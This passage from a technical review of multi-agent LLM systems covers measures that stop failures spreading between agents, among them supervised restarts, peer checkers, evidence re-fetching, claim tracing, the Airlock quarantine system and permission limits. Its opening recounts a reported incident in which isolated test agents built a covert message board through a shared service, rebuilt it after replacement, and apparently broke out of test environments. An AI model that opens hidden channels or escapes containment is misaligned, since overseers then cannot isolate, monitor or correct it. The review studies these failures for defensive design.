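The incident is a counterexample to the last of the five premises, that no other channel connects the parts. OpenAI had separated the agents, but each was allowed to use the common service, so a list of permissions would have looked normal. The channel arose because one agent could leave something in the service and another could read it. Zhan and colleagues point out that a shared workspace can create the same kind of channel in a hierarchy, even if every agent gets its permissions from a single manager.

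In the Arden task, removing the shared fact sheet would therefore not be enough to separate the finance team from the market team. The revenue worker's figure of 48 million could still reach the competitor worker through any other service that both teams can read and write, such as a store of saved search results. A builder has to look for every service that two agents share, including those not intended for communication.

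Replacing the agents also worked poorly as containment. The new agents started without the old message board and built another one. They were instances of similar models, in the same kind of test and with access to a similar service, and they apparently found the same opportunity.

Detection was not enough either. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the activity before the company stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

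But the incident provides very little evidence about how errors pass between layers. The isolation that failed was between agents working side by side, not between a worker and the manager that reads its report. The agents also used the channel to cooperate, whereas an ordinary mistake spreads without any agent intending it. A single incident, with unusual models and reduced safeguards, can't show how often separation fails in ordinary systems.

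## Tests of measures meant to stop a failure from spreading

Replacing the agents didn't end the incident at OpenAI, because the conditions that led them to build a message board were still in place. Containment measures remove only some of the causes or effects of a failure. Researchers have tested restarts, checks, second routes for evidence, tools that trace a false claim through a system, and limits on what agents may do. Most of the tests are small, and the people who built a measure usually ran the test.

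### Restarting and replacing agents

Some builders of agent systems use supervision trees much as Erlang programmers do. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an assistant in which a central agent hands work to specialists such as a researcher and a writer. Each specialist is a separate process, and a supervisor restarts it if it crashes. Over a 23-day period that included 19 operating days, supervision handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes without manual intervention.

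That is about 38 timeouts per operating day, so the system would probably have needed frequent attention without supervision. But the count doesn't measure how many tasks produced a correct answer. The evidence comes from one copy of the system with one operator, and Brady presents it as an illustration rather than proof that the design works in general.

Springdrift also puts a warning in front of a specialist's report if some of the specialist's tool calls failed. In the Arden task, the finance manager would learn that the revenue worker had trouble opening the accounts, even if the worker still supplied a figure.

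*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) combines restarts with automatic repair. Its agents run on Python code written by a language model, for example to switch on a lamp when a camera detects a person. If an agent crashes, a supervisor restarts only that agent and reloads its saved data. If the code keeps producing errors, the system sends the code and the error message to a model, which rewrites the code.

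In the demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts detections of a person and divides the count by zero when it reaches ten. The division raised an error three times in four seconds. The model then repaired the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12. The demonstration took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage.

The repaired code no longer did the division by zero that the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." This division served no purpose, but a repair could remove something useful in the same way. For example, if a program stops whenever two revenue figures conflict, a model could get it running again by deleting the comparison. The demonstration was a single run, so it can't show how often repairs go wrong.

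Restarting a worker, like restarting an Erlang process, can fix only problems in the state that the restart clears. If the revenue worker has wrongly written that Arden's sales collapsed, its replacement starts without that statement in its context and may read the table correctly.

But the harness copies the brief into the new context unchanged, so if the brief names Arden Freight, each replacement worker will start on Arden Freight again. This is the main reason that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs analyzed.

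### Restarting from accepted work

Restarting from nothing also throws away good work. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) proposes restarting from the last accepted checkpoint. Agents write drafts to a temporary store, and a draft enters the permanent record only after a reviewer approves it. When an agent fails, its replacement gets the accepted work, a narrower task and outside evidence of what went wrong, because models don't reliably correct themselves when merely asked to think again.

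For example, a replacement revenue worker might learn that the 48 million figure conflicts with the debt report and that it should reread only the table of annual results. The restart can also include agents that used the failed agent's output. After a set number of failures, the problem goes to a higher level.

The weak point is the reviewer's approval, because if the reviewer has accepted the figure of 48 million, every restart loads it as established fact. Zhu has built a prototype but makes no broad claim about its performance.

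Zhan and colleagues tested returning to a checkpoint from before a fault, using the rollback function of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. No harmful action followed the alert in any of the 18 runs with corrupted content. But the median run kept only 16% of the unaffected work at risk, and the rest was lost or had to be redone. The rollbacks also repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which would be a serious problem if those actions were orders or payments.

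### Replacing an agent that underperforms

A supervisor normally waits for a crash. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, also replace agents that are still running but repeatedly fail a review. Their system works like this:

1. A planning model defines each agent's role and the criteria for judging other agents' work.
2. A component called a proxy intercepts each agent's output and assesses it against those criteria.
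3. If the output fails, the agent gets feedback and tries again.
4. If the agent keeps failing or doesn't answer in time, another component creates a replacement with revised role instructions.

The researchers randomly terminated agents, scrambled the words in agents' prompts, and scrambled the outputs agents passed to each other. On web development tasks, MA-Mesh succeeded 59.7% of the time without faults and 49.8% with all three faults. Under those faults, removing the peer assessment reduced success to 17.6%, removing the replacement step reduced it to 4.1%, and removing both reduced it to zero.

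The proxies accounted for about a third of the model costs and 17% of the running time. Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the component that creates replacements never fail.

Of these faults, scrambled prompts most resemble a bad brief. MA-Mesh can recover from them because the planning model's original specification is still intact elsewhere in the system, but that wouldn't help if the specification itself were wrong. The planning model writes both the roles and the review criteria, so if it mistakes Arden Foods for Arden Freight, the proxies may reject a correct report on Arden Foods.

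### When a checker adds information

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of getting agents to check each other. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's instructions that allows it to question the results it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts messages and corrects errors in them. The researchers added both to Self-collaboration, a linear system in which an analyzer, a coder and a tester write short programs. These are the scores with GPT-3.5:

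| | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty coder (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Damaged messages (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The faulty coder lowered the score by 32.9 points, and the two measures together recovered 31.7 of those points, or 96.4%. They recovered about 93% of the loss caused by damaged messages.

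The conditions favored checking. The programs were short enough to fit in a message, so a reviewer could see all of the work. The researchers had also deliberately given the coder faulty instructions. The checking agents ran on the same model without those instructions, so they could often have solved the problem themselves. When a model makes a mistake without such instructions, a second copy is more likely to make the same mistake.

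The two measures did much worse when Lee and colleagues retested them with GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, as a rival to their own system. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Fault | Desktop software: Challenger and Inspector | Desktop software: MA-Mesh | Science questions: Challenger and Inspector | Science questions: MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.3 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
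| Terminated agents | 4.5 | 71.1 | 35.4 | 61.9 |
| Scrambled prompts | 19.3 | 65.3 | 52.4 | 62.5 |
| Scrambled outputs | 47.4 | 67.9 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| All three | 1.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 | 61.5 |

The biggest gap is for terminated agents, because an inspector can correct a message but can't supply one that an agent never sent. The retest used different faults and tasks from the original experiment, so it doesn't refute the 96.4% figure. It does show that the figure doesn't hold for other systems and faults.

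In the retest, the Challenger and Inspector, which did the checking, also cost about three times as much as the agents doing the work and took up 38% of the running time.

Detecting more faults didn't guarantee better results. When agents' outputs were scrambled in the desktop software tasks, the Challenger and Inspector identified 86% of the affected agents and MA-Mesh identified 82%, yet MA-Mesh completed far more tasks. Lee and colleagues think the Challenger and Inspector rejected many messages that were still usable.

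A checker needs something that the first agent lacked or didn't use if it is to contribute more than a second opinion. Different evidence is the most useful. A reviewer that receives only the finance manager's half page can judge whether revenue of 48 million sounds plausible, but a reviewer that also has the page from the accounts can see that the figure is wrong.

An executable test also adds information, because its result doesn't depend on a model's opinion, though few such tests exist for a credit report.

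Using a different model as the checker can help even when it sees the same evidence, though less reliably, since models often share mistakes. When Lee and colleagues switched only the proxies from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 3 Flash, success on desktop software tasks with scrambled outputs rose from 67.9% to 85.8%. Gemini 3 Flash is a stronger model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using a different one.

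### Resending messages and fetching evidence again

The earlier topology results from Zhou and colleagues showed that a second route for evidence can rescue a run when a message goes missing. In a separate study of 1,098 runs, they tested two ways to protect a workflow:

- **Protecting execution:** the software resends lost messages and ignores duplicates.
- **Protecting evidence:** the software checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent. If it isn't, the system goes back to the source and reads the information again.

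Resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but did little when the evidence was bad. Checking the evidence raised the rate from 55.6% to 100% when part of it was missing, and from 50% to 100% when its identity was wrong. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending and ignoring duplicates prevented 72 and checking the evidence prevented the other 34, with no overlap.

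The final success rate also did not reflect errors inside the system. In the flat workflow, which has a second route, every run in the evidence test succeeded even without protection, but in 97.2% of the unprotected runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. The evidence check removed these errors without changing the success rate, so a builder who looked only at final answers would have seen no benefit from it.

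Fetching evidence again helps only if a clean source remains. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting more and more of the routes, with 18 runs in each condition. The table shows how many runs succeeded without and with both kinds of protection:

| What the fault corrupted | Sequential workflow | Flat workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first handoff and the evidence fetched again | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
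| Every route for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A check can reject bad evidence without producing the right answer. In the middle row, the sequential workflow fetched the evidence again and received another corrupted version, while the flat workflow still had its direct link. Once the fault reached that link too, neither workflow had reliable evidence, although the underlying action had worked.

Counting routes is therefore a poor way to measure redundancy. In the Arden task, the accounts are a separate source from the revenue worker's report only if the system rereads them instead of asking for another copy of the report.

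The check adds little overhead when it fetches evidence only after something fails. Compared with fetching evidence every time, this saved two network requests per fault-free run, or 15.4% of the requests in the sequential workflow and 13.3% in the flat one. The main gap is that the check misses reports that are complete and consistent but wrong, because nothing in them triggers a second reading.

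### Tracing a claim before it spreads

Another approach is to track individual claims instead of whole messages. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that intercepts every message between agents and keeps a record of where each claim came from. It works in four steps:

1. The software splits a message into separate claims and compares each one with those it has already confirmed.
2. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones and blocks claims that contradict them. Everything else counts as uncertain.
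3. Depending on the setting, it checks all uncertain claims against outside evidence, checks only those from influential agents such as summarizers, or passes them on marked as unverified.
4. If a message contains a blocked claim, it goes back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the software removes the claim and sends the rest.

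Xie and colleagues report that the layer kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs in every setting. Without protection, false claims presented as company policy or urgent security fixes reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

These attacks used claims designed to spread, so the result may not apply to ordinary mistakes. A revenue figure of 48 million would at first count as uncertain, because no confirmed claim contradicts it. The least strict setting would pass it on with a warning. The middle setting would probably check it only when the finance manager repeats it, since the revenue worker isn't an influential agent. The strictest setting would check it immediately, but it would also use searches and model calls to check nearly every other new claim in the report.

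A wrong confirmation could make matters worse. If the software checked the wrong table and confirmed 48 million, it would then block the correct figure of 84 million as a contradiction.

### Stopping agents that have already read bad data

Blocking a claim at its source is too late once other agents have used it. Zhan and colleagues developed Airlock for this situation. It records what each agent reads and writes. When an alert identifies a faulty item, Airlock follows the record forward to every agent that used the item, directly or through another agent, and to the actions those agents are about to take.

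Airlock can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses all the affected agents and holds back their output. The optimized cut looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the bad data away from protected actions. For example, it might take away an agent's permission to switch lamps but let it keep answering questions.

The optimized cut counts only blocks that can take effect before the action they are meant to stop. It can place broad holds first, and it releases unnecessary ones only after every computer involved has confirmed its instructions and the record is up to date.

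One test used a home assistant that had received a schedule with a wrong entry. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started serving requests. By then, in the median run, 15 of its 81 tasks had used the bad schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Blocking the schedule at its source stopped none of the 13 wrong commands still to come, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Both of Airlock's responses stopped all 13.

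Zhan and colleagues also compared different responses in 54 runs of other workflows with faults:

| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing connections | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop all later steps that depend on it | 54 | 38% |
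| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

When faults spread only moderately, the difference between Airlock's two responses, the optimized cut and full quarantine, wasn't statistically significant, although the cut looks better in the table. Quarantine also needed less than half as many control messages. When faults spread heavily, the cut kept all of the unaffected work, while quarantine kept only 54%.

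Airlock's biggest limitation is that something else has to raise the alert. In these comparisons, the researchers supplied an alert that named the true source. The system's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in another test, but those faults were agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, and a worker that reports 48 million does neither.

Airlock also can't remove what an agent has already read from its memory. In 55 runs in which the alert came late, the home assistant gave no correct answers under any of the responses, because the bad schedule was already in its conversation memory. Stopping its actions prevented harm, but restoring correct answers would have required a rollback.

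Keeping the record barely changed the total running time, which stayed within 8.5% of that of A2A, Google's agent framework. But the record didn't scale well. With agents at 63 sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs had no harmful actions after the alert.

Using a record of what agents read may also mark too many agents in a hierarchy as affected. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock counts everything the agent received as used. In the Arden task, the root agent receives material from both teams, so an alert about any worker whose report has gone up the hierarchy would probably mark the root as affected. Full quarantine would then pause the root, which writes the final report.

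### Limits on permissions and budgets

The software underneath Airlock also limits what each agent may do. When a parent agent creates a child, the child gets only permissions that the administrator allows for it and that the parent already has:

scope(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ scope(parent)

It follows that no agent can do more than the agents above it, however many layers there are. The revenue worker's permissions are a subset of the finance manager's, which are a subset of the root's. If the root isn't allowed to approve credit, no agent below it can, whatever its brief says.

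This guarantee holds only if every action passes through the software that enforces it. Zhu, who proposes a similar scheme, points out that a shared password or a tool that bypasses the software voids the guarantee. When actions did pass through the software, it raised an alert in all 50 runs in which agents tried to delegate beyond their permissions, after a median of 136 milliseconds.

Budgets limit how much an agent does rather than which actions it may take. Brady gives each specialist in Springdrift between five and ten turns by default and allows at most three levels of delegation. A worker stuck in a loop then stops instead of using up shared resources. But a limit can also end useful work. For example, a research agent with eight turns might run out before it finds the right table in a 180-page document.

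Neither kind of limit can stop a false belief from spreading. A permission specifies a type of action and a target, such as writing to a certain file. Sending the finance manager a report with the figure 48 million requires the same permission as sending one with 84 million. Zhan and colleagues also note that a faulty output can spread through a whole system without any agent exceeding its permissions.

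Permissions can limit the damage from a false belief. If the agents are allowed to write a credit report but not to approve or refuse credit, a wrong figure can't lead to a decision until a person has read the report.

Tight permissions can also make checking harder. If the finance manager isn't allowed to open Arden's accounts, it can't investigate a suspicious figure itself. In Springdrift, specialists can report only to the agent that called them and can't contact the operator. This keeps a compromised specialist from manipulating the operator, but a specialist with a wrong brief can object only to the agent that wrote it.

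### The measures in the Arden task

The table shows what each measure could do in the three cases:

| Measure | (a) The revenue worker crashes | (b) It reports 48 million | (c) The briefs name Arden Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart or replacement | Usually works | Works only after something rejects the figure | Repeats the wrong brief |
| Reviewer | Has no report to correct | Can correct the figure if it has the accounts | Can catch the name if it has the supplier's question |
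| Fetching evidence again | Doesn't replace the unfinished work | Works if a check triggers it and the new reading is right | Fetches the wrong company's accounts again |
| Tracing claims | Has no claim to trace | Can block the figure if it checks the accounts | Can block the name if the supplier's question is among the confirmed claims |
| Airlock | Has little to contain | Finds the agents that used the figure, once there is an alert | Finds the agents that used the brief, once there is an alert |
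| Permissions and budgets | Limit repeated attempts | Prevent automatic decisions based on the figure | Prevent automatic decisions about the wrong company |

Of the effective ways to handle the crash, the one that uses the fewest resources combines a time limit, one replacement worker and a clear notice to the finance manager if the replacement also fails. If the worker crashed because the accounts were too long for its context, the replacement needs a smaller task, such as finding the page with annual results before reading anything else. If the crashed worker had already sent an email, the harness also has to pass that information to the replacement.

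A check has to detect the wrong figure before any of the other measures can start. For example, a program could look for the figure on the page the worker cites. If the figure isn't there, a new worker could reread the table, with a note about the mismatch. The system would then have to find every agent that had already used 48 million, including any that took it from the shared fact sheet.

If the program misses the error, as it would with a figure from the wrong column, the remaining steps begin only when a reviewer who has the page notices the mistake.

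The most important check for the wrong-company error is comparing the briefs with the supplier's original question, ideally before the finance workers start.

Tracing helps if the supplier notices the mistake only after reading the finished report. The record would show that the finance manager's briefs affected both finance workers, the finance manager's half page and the final report. If no market worker had used the finance team's figures, the system could keep the market team's half page and repeat only the finance work and the final report.
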